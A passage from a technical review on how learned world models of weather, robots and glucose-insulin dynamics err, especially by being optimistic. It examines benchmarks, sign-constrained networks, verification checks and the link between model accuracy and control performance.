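| Physics-based ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| The same, corrected statistically | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

A ratio above 1 in the third column means that records were more frequent than the forecasts implied, so the forecasts were optimistic. The physics-based ensemble was optimistic, the statistical correction made it too pessimistic, and the AI models were close to right.

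This result is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local heat record is much less novel than a regime missing from the training data. A record for an April morning can be an ordinary temperature for a May afternoon, or for an April morning closer to the equator, so the network has probably learned from many similar states. The study also covers only heat over land in 2022, whereas the comparison it conflicts with includes wind. Together, the studies suggest that a network can handle conditions new to one place if its training data contain similar conditions, and that removing the whole regime is a harder test.

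The argument about averages is less reassuring for a safety proof than for a weather service, because a verifier treats the average as the only possible outcome, as in the example of the slipping object.

### Small disturbances that grow too slowly

A model can forecast well and still be wrong about how fast small disturbances grow. In the atmosphere, the smallest disturbances grow fastest and then spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast (the butterfly effect in its strict sense). In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, very small disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI weather models, they grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size.

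Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out fast and small-scale motion. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained six pairs of networks, with one network in each pair to forecast and the other to run time backwards. All had the same architecture and loss function, and only how much of the system the data contained varied. Networks trained on just the slow variables, at ten times the time step of the equations, forecast those variables best. Networks trained on the full data had errors about seven times as large, but they reproduced the rapid growth.

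With the incomplete data, disturbances in the model's slow variables grew exponentially at about one-eighth of the true rate. A disturbance that grows a thousandfold in the true system would therefore grow only 2.4-fold in the model. If a verifier passed a box of starting states through such a network, the box would spread far too slowly and the reachable set would be too small. Nobody has tried this with a weather model, but the same thing could happen if a machine vibrates a hundred times a second and its recorder takes ten samples a second.

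The networks trained to predict weather backwards in time support this explanation. Friction and mixing erase differences between states, so running the equations backwards amplifies tiny errors and the solution soon blows up. Yet a network trained on reanalysis could predict past weather with some skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. The dynamics it learned were evidently smoother than the real ones.

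The evidence from a full-scale weather model is harder to interpret. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With the 24-hour network, small disturbances grew slowly and forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, disturbances grew at close to the rate in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour network must run 24 times as often to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to accumulate, and it produced small-scale variations that the reanalysis barely contains. Some of its faster growth may therefore be an artefact.

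Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that a network's output can differ from a physics-based model's without being wrong. Both kinds of model behave similarly for larger disturbances. That may be why GenCast, which doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect, could still give reliable probabilities for heat records.

### Actions that should make a robot fail

Robot world models have a different gap in their training data. People who record robots mostly keep the successful attempts, so the data contains few missed grasps or dropped objects. *MiraBench* tests whether the models can still predict these failures.

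The test takes a recorded action sequence that succeeded and alters it in one of six ways: the gripper squeezes too weakly, it opens too early, it overshoots the object, the object slips while the robot carries it, the contact oscillates, or the wrist tilts. The world model generates one video from the original actions and one from the altered actions, both starting from the same image. A vision-language model judges whether a video shows success by majority vote over seven of its late frames. If the video of the altered actions still shows success, the world model counts as optimistic. The benchmark reports the share of cases in which that video shows the failure.

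This share ranged from 13% to 87% across 12 models. It fell when developers trained a model further on successful demonstrations. For the 2-billion-parameter version of the world model DreamDojo, such training raised the completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92% and lowered the share of preserved failures from 49% to 23%. A developer who tested only normal tasks would have seen only the improvement. The 14-billion-parameter version preserved only 13% of failures with or without this training, so the larger size did not help preserve failures.

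These figures are rough. Nearly all the published scores are multiples of 1/39, so each seems to be based on about 39 videos. If so, the fall from 49% to 23% is a drop from 19 videos to 9, which is unlikely to be chance, but many of the smaller differences between models could be. The highest score, 87%, belongs to a video model that produced recognisable successes less often in a pilot study because its videos were poor. The pilot study also gives two optimism rates for another model, 62.1% in the text and 35.7% in the table.

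The benchmark also assumes that the altered actions would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu and colleagues used the same six alterations but executed every altered sequence. In LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded, and even at the highest severity only 158 of 336 failed. On a real arm, however, 107 of 140 altered sequences failed, and the severities in the two studies may not match. A world model that predicts success for a slightly tilted wrist may still be right, but a benchmark that doesn't execute the actions will count this as optimism.

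### A robot that succeeds and a model that cannot tell success from failure

Xu and colleagues executed the sequences and obtained 484 verified failures on Goal, one group of LIBERO tasks. They tested Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses the robot's actions, predicts the resulting images, and gives each predicted outcome a value that should be higher for success. They counted values above 0.5 as predictions of success but did not assume that the value is a true probability.

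After fine-tuning on the official data, the model rated 80% of the failures as successes. The average value was 0.602 for failures and 0.605 for successes. A randomly chosen success had a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet the robot completed 96% of its tasks with this network, so its performance did not reveal the problem. The robot rarely needed accurate predictions about bad actions because it had learned to choose good ones. A planner that compares candidate actions, or a verifier that looks for the worst one, would need those predictions.

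Of the 2,000 official training records, 300 were failed runs, so a lack of failures alone doesn't explain the result. Repeating those runs more often during training lowered optimism only to 78%. Memorization may play a part, because most of the altered sequences came from demonstrations that the model had seen succeed during training. For the 53 failures that came from other demonstrations, optimism was only 28%, which implies about 86% for the rest. But those 53 came from just three demonstrations, so the difference could also reflect the particular tasks involved.

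### What training on failures repairs

The obvious repair is to add failures to the training data. In their version, CureWM, Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, executed the altered sequences, and added the resulting 242 failures and 580 successes, all from the Goal tasks. The table compares fine-tuning on the official data alone with fine-tuning on the official data plus these sequences. A false alarm is a success that the model rates as a failure.

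| Task group | Failures rated as successes | False alarms | Chance that a success gets a higher value than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The 30% for Goal comes from the best of four training runs. The average over all four is 38%.

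A low rate of optimism can mislead. On LIBERO-10, the model rated almost everything as a failure, so it missed few failures but could not tell them from successes. The 0.5 threshold may partly explain this. During training, the value of a successful run shrinks by 1% for every step that remains, so it drops below 0.5 when success is 69 or more steps away, and LIBERO-10 contains long tasks. But the last column, which doesn't depend on any threshold, is also at chance.

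Wrong labels can produce the same illusion. In one variant, Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, compared with 17% with correct labels, but the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.147, because the model had become pessimistic about everything. An engineer cannot use such a model to choose a safe action, even though its pessimism cannot produce false assurance.

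The kind of failure in the data also matters. Xu and colleagues ran the robot's own controller for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 natural failures, more than 60% of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 made by altering demonstrations, with the same number per task. The gap between the average values for successes and failures was 0.014 with the natural failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations.

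A short calculation suggests a reason. An altered sequence and its original start from the same situation, but one succeeds and the other fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. The best it can do is 1/2, which gives the usual logarithmic loss a value of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per example, however long the training lasts. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. If each situation comes with only one action, ignoring the action doesn't increase the loss. Of the 140 natural failures, 69 had a recorded success from the same starting state, but the actions in the two runs differed from the first step. An altered sequence, in contrast, matches its original until the alteration begins. The two kinds of failure also differed in type and timing, so the experiment doesn't prove that pairing made the difference.

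The most informative experiment left one kind of alteration out of training and then tested the model on it. In one group of tests, optimism about weak grips fell from 60% to between 24% and 40% even when training included no examples of them, but optimism about tilted wrists rose from 58% to 70% when those were left out. Training on some failures can therefore improve or worsen predictions about others, and the engineer cannot tell which without examples of the failure she left out. Even with all six kinds of alteration in the training data, the model did not get better at recognising failures from oscillating contact. It did get better at recognising failures from tilted wrists, but false alarms there rose from 35% to 68%.

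The repair also worked on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. A prediction counted as success-like if the predicted image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. Over two test rounds with 15 failures each, success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. This measure overstated optimism. In the first round, it counted 13 of 15 predictions as success-like before the repair and 6 after. Three people who judged the same videos without knowing which model had made them saw success in 8 before the repair and none after.

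Better prediction of failures did not make the robots better at their tasks. On the Goal tasks, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 94.8%. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, brief training on failed grasps cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30, though longer training brought them back up to 26. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit when the controller used the repaired values to choose among candidate actions.

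### Repair without recorded failures

Executing thousands of bad actions is expensive on hardware, and for some plants it is not feasible. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead alters recorded robot motions so that the gripper ends up somewhere else, and has a world model generate the videos. Nobody knows what would have happened, but people can still spot many errors, such as an object rising with a gripper that missed it. The team collected human judgments on about 45,000 videos, trained a second network to detect such defects, and used its scores as a reward for training the world model further.

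On 160 altered action sequences, human judges found implausible interactions between robot and object in 48% of the videos before this training and in 6% after it. Not all of these defects were optimistic, but false successes were a large part of the motivation for the training.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the generated videos give the right success rates. They took 240 action sequences from four robot controllers, covering three tasks at two levels of difficulty, and compared the outcome in each video with the outcome in a conventional simulator. For a baseline world model, the predicted success rate followed the line

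predicted = 0.087 + 0.919 × true.

The baseline was most optimistic about the worst controllers. It would predict a success rate of 8.7% for a controller that always fails and 55% for one with a true rate of 50%, and its bias would vanish at 100%. For the repaired model, the line was −0.009 + 1.032 × the true rate, which is almost exact. The repaired model's average error per combination of task, controller and difficulty was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. In total, it predicted one success too many out of 240.

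The method can only remove errors that are visible in the video. If a grasp is slightly too weak to hold a bottle, a video in which the bottle stays in the gripper still looks plausible, so the reward network has no basis for penalizing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may reward interactions that look right but are physically wrong. The success-rate test was also open-loop, with actions fixed in advance, so no controller could react to a wrong image and cause further errors.

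### At the edge between success and failure

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did close the loop in *WorldFailBench*. The world model generates an image, the controller chooses its next actions from it, and the world model generates the next image in response. They also ran the same controllers in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, and compared the results. Besides overall success, they looked at small changes in the scene that turn success into failure, which is where a safety limit would have to lie.

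To find such changes, they moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the controller ten times at each step. They kept pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, which gave 60 pairs for RoboTwin. They ran each of seven world models ten times at both steps in every pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model predicted a smaller change in success rate than the simulator showed. In one example, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

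Choosing pairs for their large differences could by itself have produced much of this result. If the true success rate is 50% at both steps, ten runs at each will differ by 30 points or more 26% of the time by luck. Against such a pair, even a perfect world model would seem to understate the change. The appendix of *WorldFailBench* describes a sound remedy. Zhang and colleagues fixed the list of pairs, ran the simulator ten more times at each step with new random seeds, and used only the new runs for the comparison. They kept every pair, even if its difference had shrunk or reversed. Two batches of fresh simulator runs differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average, so luck explains very little of the result.

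Even with fresh runs, the selection biases the results towards underestimates. All the pairs lie where the simulator changes steeply, and when its success rate falls from 100% to 0%, no model can predict a larger change, so almost any error is an underestimate. The search also could not find places where a world model predicts a steep change and the simulator shows none. And since the seven models share the same 60 pairs, the 420 comparisons are not independent. The direction of the predicted change is better evidence, because the selection doesn't favour one answer. Fresh simulator runs agreed on the direction in 95% to 100% of cases. The best world model got it right in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, though the best model for orientation was not the best for size.

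A world model can understate the effect of a change and still be pessimistic. On LIBERO-10, where Xu and colleagues found almost nothing but false alarms, Zhang and colleagues also found pessimistic models. When they turned a book by a further 10°, the controller's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% in both positions. In another LIBERO-10 task, one model predicted that the robot would fail to grasp a can of soup in 98% to 100% of runs, while the true failure rate was 18% to 36%. World models trained mainly on successful demonstrations are therefore not always optimistic. In long closed-loop tasks, errors in the images may add up until the controller can no longer finish the task.

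### Ranking controllers

Developers often use world models to decide which of several controllers is best, which requires less accuracy than checking whether a controller meets a safety limit. If a model adds ten percentage points to every controller's success rate, the ranking is still right, but a controller that succeeds 85% of the time will appear to meet a 90% requirement.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between predicted and true success rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between −0.31 and 0.60 for their seven models, while repeated simulator runs reached 0.94. The two studies used different world models and different tests. Li and colleagues correlated 24 combinations of task, controller and difficulty, so a model can score well just by predicting lower success on harder tasks. Zhang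 and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing five controllers within each task and then averaging over tasks. Their controllers also reacted to the generated images, whereas Li and colleagues used fixed actions.

A model that ranks controllers fairly well can still be wrong about why they fail. When Zhang and colleagues compared how often each controller failed at each stage of a task, the model with the correlation of 0.60 had one of only 0.05. For one controller arranging blocks by size, 66% of the simulator runs failed while the robot was grasping the smallest block. In another world model's videos, only 6% failed at that stage, and 46% failed while the robot was putting a block down. An engineer who relied on those videos would work on the placing instead of the grasp.

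## Experiments that compare prediction accuracy with behaviour in the loop

A world model's errors about why a robot fails are hard to detect, because nobody can write down in advance what the video of a failed grasp should look like. A blood glucose model is easier to check because insulin lowers blood glucose. If an extra dose raises glucose in the model, the model is wrong, even if it predicts the recordings accurately.

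People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and sets each dose using a model of the patient. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as low, and very low values can cause coma or death. The pump cannot remove insulin, so after an overdose the patient has to eat or drink sugar.

### An accurate model with the wrong sign

In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) trained three small networks on patients' records from a clinical trial. Each network takes the past half hour of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals, and predicts glucose one hour ahead. The plain network mixes all inputs from the start. The split network first processes glucose and insulin separately, and the constrained network is a split network with restrictions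 on its weights. The table compares them with a baseline that predicts no change in glucose.

| Model | Root mean square test error | Predictions within 20% | Can extra insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46 mg/dL | 63% | yes |
| Split | 47 mg/dL | 62% | yes, by up to 250 mg/dL per unit |
| Constrained | 46 mg/dL | 61% | no |
| No change | 56 mg/dL | 58% | no |

An engineer who chose by test accuracy would have no reason to prefer the constrained network, and might well pick the plain one.

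Kushner and colleagues say the wrong sign comes from meals. Patients take their largest doses just before eating, and the food raises glucose before the insulin lowers it. The networks are trained on the dose but not the meal, so they predict that insulin raises glucose.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and the patient always takes one unit per 12 g. A meal with 60 g of carbohydrate then adds 240 mg/dL, the 5 units taken with it remove 200, and glucose rises by 40. A model fitted only to insulin and glucose data learns that each unit raises glucose by 8 mg/dL. Its held-out error is zero because the patient doses the same way in the held-out data. If the patient then takes 2 units without food when glucose is 140 mg/dL, the model predicts 156, but glucose falls to 60. A correct proof about the model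 could therefore show that this dose keeps glucose above 70, even though it takes the patient's glucose below that limit.

Even with meals added as an input, this patient's data don't determine the model's coefficients. If the model predicts a change of α per gram and β per unit, every pair with 12α + β = 8 fits the data perfectly, including both the true pair (4, −40) and (0, 8).

The explanation is plausible, but Kushner and colleagues did not test it separately. They had already discarded sequences with a meal between the last input and the predicted time, but the remaining sequences could still include meals eaten during the half hour of inputs and meals that patients forgot to log.

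The distribution of the data fits the explanation. People with high glucose often take a correction dose without eating, so the records show glucose falling after insulin. The two unconstrained networks broke the rule least in this range and more at normal and low glucose. Only 6% of the readings were below 70 mg/dL, compared with 48% above 180. With so few low readings, an overall error of 46 mg/dL is compatible with an error of 80 in the low range and 43 elsewhere.

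### Checking the sign with two copies of the network

Kushner and colleagues test whether extra insulin can ever raise a prediction by comparing two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units larger in the second. They then find the largest possible value of the second copy's prediction minus the first's. If it is zero or less, such an increase in that dose cannot raise the prediction for any allowed input, and they move on to the next of the seven doses.

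They compute the largest z with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear expression in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron outputs y = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a always lies between −M and M, then four inequalities and one switch b, equal to 0 or 1, reproduce the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Mb, y ≤ a + M(1 − b).

The constraints force y = a when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The plain network has 16 hidden neurons, so its two copies need 32 switches, a small problem for modern solvers.

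The search covered glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL from one reading to the next. In the split network, an extra 0.1 units given 15 minutes earlier could raise the prediction by about 25 mg/dL. The figure of 250 mg/dL per unit is this increase multiplied by ten, not the predicted effect of a whole unit.

The solver also returns the inputs that produce a violation. In one early example, glucose jumped up and down by 25 mg/dL every five minutes, which patients' readings seldom do. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the search using the glucose readings from each of 10,800 recorded half-hour periods, varying only the insulin. The worst violations were almost as large as before.

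In one of these recordings, glucose fell from 81 to 72 mg/dL over 25 minutes and then to 43. The split network predicted 181 mg/dL an hour later with a dose of 0.21 units 15 minutes before the last reading, and 208 mg/dL with a dose of 0.31 units. This error is optimistic about low glucose because the extra insulin raises the predicted glucose, when it would actually bring the patient closer to the unsafe set.

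The last drop, of 29 mg/dL in five minutes, exceeds the limit of 25 that Kushner and colleagues had called clinically reasonable, so the reading of 43 may be a sensor fault. A controller has to cope with sensor faults too, but the case is weaker evidence about ordinary lows than it seems. The limit on glucose changes also matters beyond this case, since tightening it from 25 to 15 mg/dL reduced the split network's worst violation by more than half, or about 15 mg/dL per 0.1 units.

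Raising the maximum allowed dose to 10 units, almost twice the largest recorded dose, made no difference because the worst violations occurred at small doses. A check that only warns about doses outside the recorded range would therefore have missed them.

The constrained network avoids the problem by restricting the signs of its weights. Weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer must be zero or negative, and all later weights on the way to the output must be zero or positive. The product of the weights along any path from an insulin dose to the prediction is therefore zero or negative, so more insulin can never raise the prediction. During training, the software sets any weight that violates its restriction to zero. According to the table, the restrictions worsened one accuracy measure by two percentage points and did not change the other.

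The restriction determines the sign of insulin's predicted effect but not its size. The no-change baseline passes the same test because it ignores insulin. A constrained network would also pass if it predicted that 2 units of insulin lower glucose from 120 to 110 mg/dL when they really lower it to 40, even though that prediction would be dangerously optimistic. Kushner and colleagues ran no controller with any of their networks, so the study shows that the models can be wrong about insulin but doesn't measure how often a pump would have given a harmful dose.

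Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, applied the two-copy check to a much more detailed model made of ten small networks. Each network replaces one equation of a physiological model, such as the one for insulin absorption under the skin. The equations determine whether each output should rise or fall with each input, so the check has many more signs to test. Two of the ten networks passed completely. The other eight broke a rule by tiny amounts, at most 0.02 mg/dL for the network that predicts the change in blood glucose.

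This result applies to the model of an average patient, which was trained on simulated data. To represent one person, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues add a second network, trained on two weeks of that person's records. This network also receives the quantities that describe insulin's effect, but they don't report checking the signs of its response to them. The combined model could therefore get the effect of insulin wrong even though the average model gets it right.

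### From a wrong sign to a wrong dose

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, used two networks to choose doses. Both receive glucose, insulin and carbohydrates. One takes the raw values, while the other first passes insulin and carbohydrates through fixed filters that approximate how slowly the body absorbs them. For predictions an hour ahead, the root mean square error was 33.2 mg/dL with raw inputs and 33.5 mg/dL with filtered ones.

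They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Insulin raised the predicted glucose in the raw network but mainly lowered it in the filtered one. The raw network made this mistake even though its inputs included meal data and the team had picked the patient with the most complete records out of twelve. Another patient in the dataset had logged only 31 of at least 141 meals.

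SHAP is easier to apply to large networks than an exhaustive search is, but it explains predictions on recorded data, in which insulin and meals occur together. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* warns that correlated inputs and a model's time lags can distort these explanations. The two-copy check avoids this problem because it changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

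The dosing rule of Prendin and colleagues applies two hours after a meal if glucose is still above 180 mg/dL. It chooses the dose i that minimises

(predicted glucose − 120)² + 10i².

If the model predicts that insulin raises glucose and predicted glucose is already above 120, both terms grow with the dose i, so the best dose is zero. With the raw network, the rule recommended no insulin in any of the five post-meal periods tested. With the filtered network and a half-hour prediction, it recommended a median of 4.3 units, and the median time in the normal range rose from 61% to 81%. No glucose value fell below 70.

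The wrong sign led to too little insulin here, but only because the rule never acts below 180 mg/dL. Suppose the rule could act at any level, and the model predicts 80 mg/dL without insulin and a rise of 8 mg/dL for each unit given. The rule then minimises (−40 + 8i)² + 10i², which gives i = 4.3, so it would give 4.3 units of insulin to someone whose glucose is heading towards the low range. A simple limit on when the controller may act can therefore matter more for safety than the accuracy of its model.

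These results come from one patient and five periods, and the patient never took the recommended doses. Prendin and colleagues instead simulated the outcomes with a physiological model they had fitted to the patient's data. Insulin correctly lowers glucose in that model, but the size of the improvement depends on how well the fit holds for those doses.

*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in a different type of model, the Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to past cases and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The data came from 95 hospital patients who injected insulin several times a day. Only 68% of the predictions for type 1 diabetes and 59% of those for type 2 had the right physiological behaviour without constraints, but nearly all did once the signs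 were constrained.

Cai and colleagues' model adds a flexible curve to a straight line. The constraint makes the line fall steeply enough as the dose increases to outweigh the curve's steepest possible rise. Accuracy also improved, with the average error after meals falling from 41 to 34 mg/dL in the patients with type 2 diabetes. Kushner and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy, perhaps because they had weeks of data per person, whereas Cai and colleagues started making recommendations after two days. With so little data, a known physical law supplies information that the records lack.

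Cai and colleagues also show examples in which the dosing method, run with the unconstrained model, changed the dose in the wrong direction. They don't report how often this happened. The comparison was retrospective and used the clinicians' doses as the reference, so it cannot show how the other doses would have affected the patients.

### Likelihood and reward

In glucose control, engineers can identify the bad model by checking it against a known law. Most plants have no such law, and engineers hope that a better fit to the data will at least lead to better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this hope on two simulated plants, a cart that has to balance a pole and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They trained 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the runner. A planner used each model to try out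 many sequences of commands, then carried out the one with the best predicted result. The reward measured how well the plant then did its task.

Each model was scored by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to recorded outcomes, on three kinds of data. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert control tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. There was no clear relation between reward and likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states and commands.

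A planner that balances the pole well never visits most of those states, so a model can be inaccurate there without reducing the planner's reward. However, models trained only on data from the controller's own runs became steadily worse over the rest of the range as training continued. This is a serious drawback for a safety proof, because a disturbance can push the plant into states that the controller normally avoids.

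Lambert and colleagues also measured reward during training. For the cart, models that predict a probability distribution reached their best reward long before their best validation score. With further training, the reward fell while the validation score was still slowly improving. The usual practice of keeping the model with the best validation score would therefore have selected a worse model for control.

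The researchers then tested how far they could reduce a model's reward without reducing its likelihood. They started with a cart model that gave a reward of 176 when used for planning, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. A search algorithm looked for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, averaged over a handful of trials, while the likelihood on validation data rose slightly. The commands planned with the original and altered models looked alike except for a peak at one moment.

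The likelihood barely changes because a rare large error has little effect on the average. If a model predicts a normal distribution, an error of e standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood of that sample by e²/2. An error of three standard deviations on one sample in 200 therefore lowers the average by 4.5/200 = 0.0225. The attacked model's average was 4.8, and an improvement of about 0.023 on each of the other 199 samples would offset the loss.

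The attack shows that a model with high validation likelihood can still produce a bad controller. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for low reward. In the thousands of normally trained models, which are the evidence on that question, likelihood and reward were related, but loosely. Reward is also a different measure from safety, since a controller can lose reward by being slow or earn a high reward while passing close to the unsafe set.

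### When a small enough error is harmless

For linear plants, an engineer can calculate how model error affects control. She can estimate the plant's equations from data and design the controller as if the estimates were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. In 2017, Sarah Dean and colleagues simulated this approach for the linear-quadratic regulator, and some of the resulting controllers failed to stabilise the true plant. They proposed designing for the worst plant within the estimated error instead, and proved that such a controller's performance loss, compared with the optimal controller, is at most proportional to the error. Horia Mania, Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht replied in 2019 that certainty equivalence does better once the error is small enough, because its performance loss shrinks with the square of the error.

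A plant with one state shows both effects. Suppose

xₖ₊₁ = 1.01xₖ + uₖ + wₖ,

where w is random noise with standard deviation 1. Left alone, x grows by 1% per step. The cost per step is 0.001x² + u², so large commands are expensive. The engineer knows the effect of u but has to estimate the growth factor. If her estimate is â, the regulator is u = −kx with k = âp/(1 + p), where p is the positive solution of p = 0.001 + â²p/(1 + p).

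| Estimated growth factor | Gain k | True factor with control, 1.01 − k | Extra cost on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 1.001 | unlimited (unstable) |
| 0.97 | 0.013 | 0.997 | 308% |
| 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.987 | 36% |
| 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.979 | 7% |
| 1.01 (exact) | 0.042 | 0.968 | 0% |
| 1.03 | 0.072 | 0.938 | 17% |
| 1.07 | 0.142 | 0.868 | 95% |

Small errors in the estimate raise the cost only a little. An estimate that is 0.01 too low adds 7% to the cost. Halving this error reduces the extra cost to 1.7%, about a quarter of what it was, as Mania, Tu and Recht's result suggests.

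Larger errors do much more harm when the estimate is too low than when it is too high. If the estimate is too high, the controller issues stronger commands than necessary, but the loop remains stable in all the cases shown. If it is too low, the model predicts that x will die down with little help, so the regulator issues weaker commands than the plant needs. The loop is unstable when the estimate is below about 0.957. Optimisation makes the controller vulnerable to optimistic errors because it selects the weakest commands that work in the model, and these can be too weak for the plant.

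The danger is hard to detect from held-out data. If the recordings come from an operator who keeps the standard deviation of x at 2, the estimate of 0.95 raises the one-step prediction error by only 0.7%. The danger may also go undetected in a short trial on the plant, because without noise a deviation would take about 620 steps to double.

The design fails less often when more data are available. With n recorded steps from this operator, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/(2√n). The chance of an estimate low enough to make the loop unstable is then roughly 30% for 25 steps, 14% for 100, 1.6% for 400 and 0.04% for 1,000. The two results are therefore compatible, because the engineer needs a margin for error when data are scarce, but the margin does more harm than good when data are plentiful.

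The reassuring half of this result is hard to apply to learned models of more complicated plants. In this experiment, a single number describes the model's whole error, and every recorded step helps to reduce it. But when a neural network models a vehicle, more recordings of dry roads do not reduce its error on ice.

### Training a model for the controller that will use it

Several research groups have tried to make the model accurate where the controller needs it by changing the training objective. Lambert and colleagues gave less weight to training samples far from the best trajectory for the task. This improved the cart's reward with small training sets, but results varied more with large ones. Performance dropped when the training samples lay too close to the best trajectory, because the model predicted poorly once the cart strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory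 in advance. A safety proof would need more weight on states near the unsafe set, which a good trajectory avoids.

Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on the problem into four families. Methods in one family correct for the difference between the training data and the states that the controller visits. Another family treats learning the model and choosing the commands as a single problem of probabilistic inference. A third builds the planner into the training, so that the result of the plan directly changes the model's parameters.

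In the most common family, value equivalence, the model only has to predict the right value, meaning the total reward still to come, and can be wrong about the states. For the braking car, such a model could predict the wrong position and speed as long as it predicted the final distance to the obstacle correctly. That would be enough for a proof about this obstacle, but the model could be useless for a proof about the lorry behind, because the value it learned includes no information about the lorry.

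If the controller must learn from a fixed set of recordings, designers often penalise the predicted reward wherever the model seems uncertain. This discourages the optimiser from exploiting gaps in the data, but only where the model's uncertainty is visible, and it was not visible in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* limits how far a network can depart from a reference model that encodes established knowledge. It reports that its networks obeyed such limits far better than conventionally trained ones in tests on a car, drones and an artificial pancreas. But if the reference model understates the effect of insulin, the network may understate it too.

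Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues train their networks for individual patients with a loss that multiplies the squared error by 8.5 when true glucose is 70 mg/dL or less and the model predicts a higher value. They chose 8.5 so that the models would reproduce the overall time that patients spend below 70 mg/dL.

The penalty reduces optimism but may not remove it. Suppose that glucose will be 60 mg/dL in one case out of ten and 120 in the other nine, and that the inputs do not distinguish the cases. The best prediction under ordinary squared error is 114. With the factor of 8.5 it is 91, which is still above 70. The factor would have to be 45 to bring the prediction down to 70, and the model would then also raise an alarm in the nine harmless cases.

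The results for 394 individual models show a similar pattern:

| Situation | Recorded time below 70 mg/dL | Simulated time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Around meals | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| During physical activity | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| During sleep | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Over all situations, the simulated time passed a statistical test of equivalence with a margin of one percentage point, which is generous when the recorded value is only 3%. The models failed the test around meals and during physical activity, where they were optimistic, and they were pessimistic during sleep. The good overall result therefore comes partly from errors that cancel, and an engineer who tests a new mealtime dosing rule on these models will see fewer lows than patients would have.

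## Verified controllers tried outside their model, and accidents with incomplete models

The dosing rules for glucose had no safety proof, so errors in their models could cause harm but not false assurance in the strict sense. Few studies take a controller that was proved safe on a model and run it on something other than that model, which is necessary to observe false assurance. Published proofs about neural plant models often cover only the network, and the clearest trials outside the model involve equations engineers wrote by hand.

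### Proofs that treat the network as the plant

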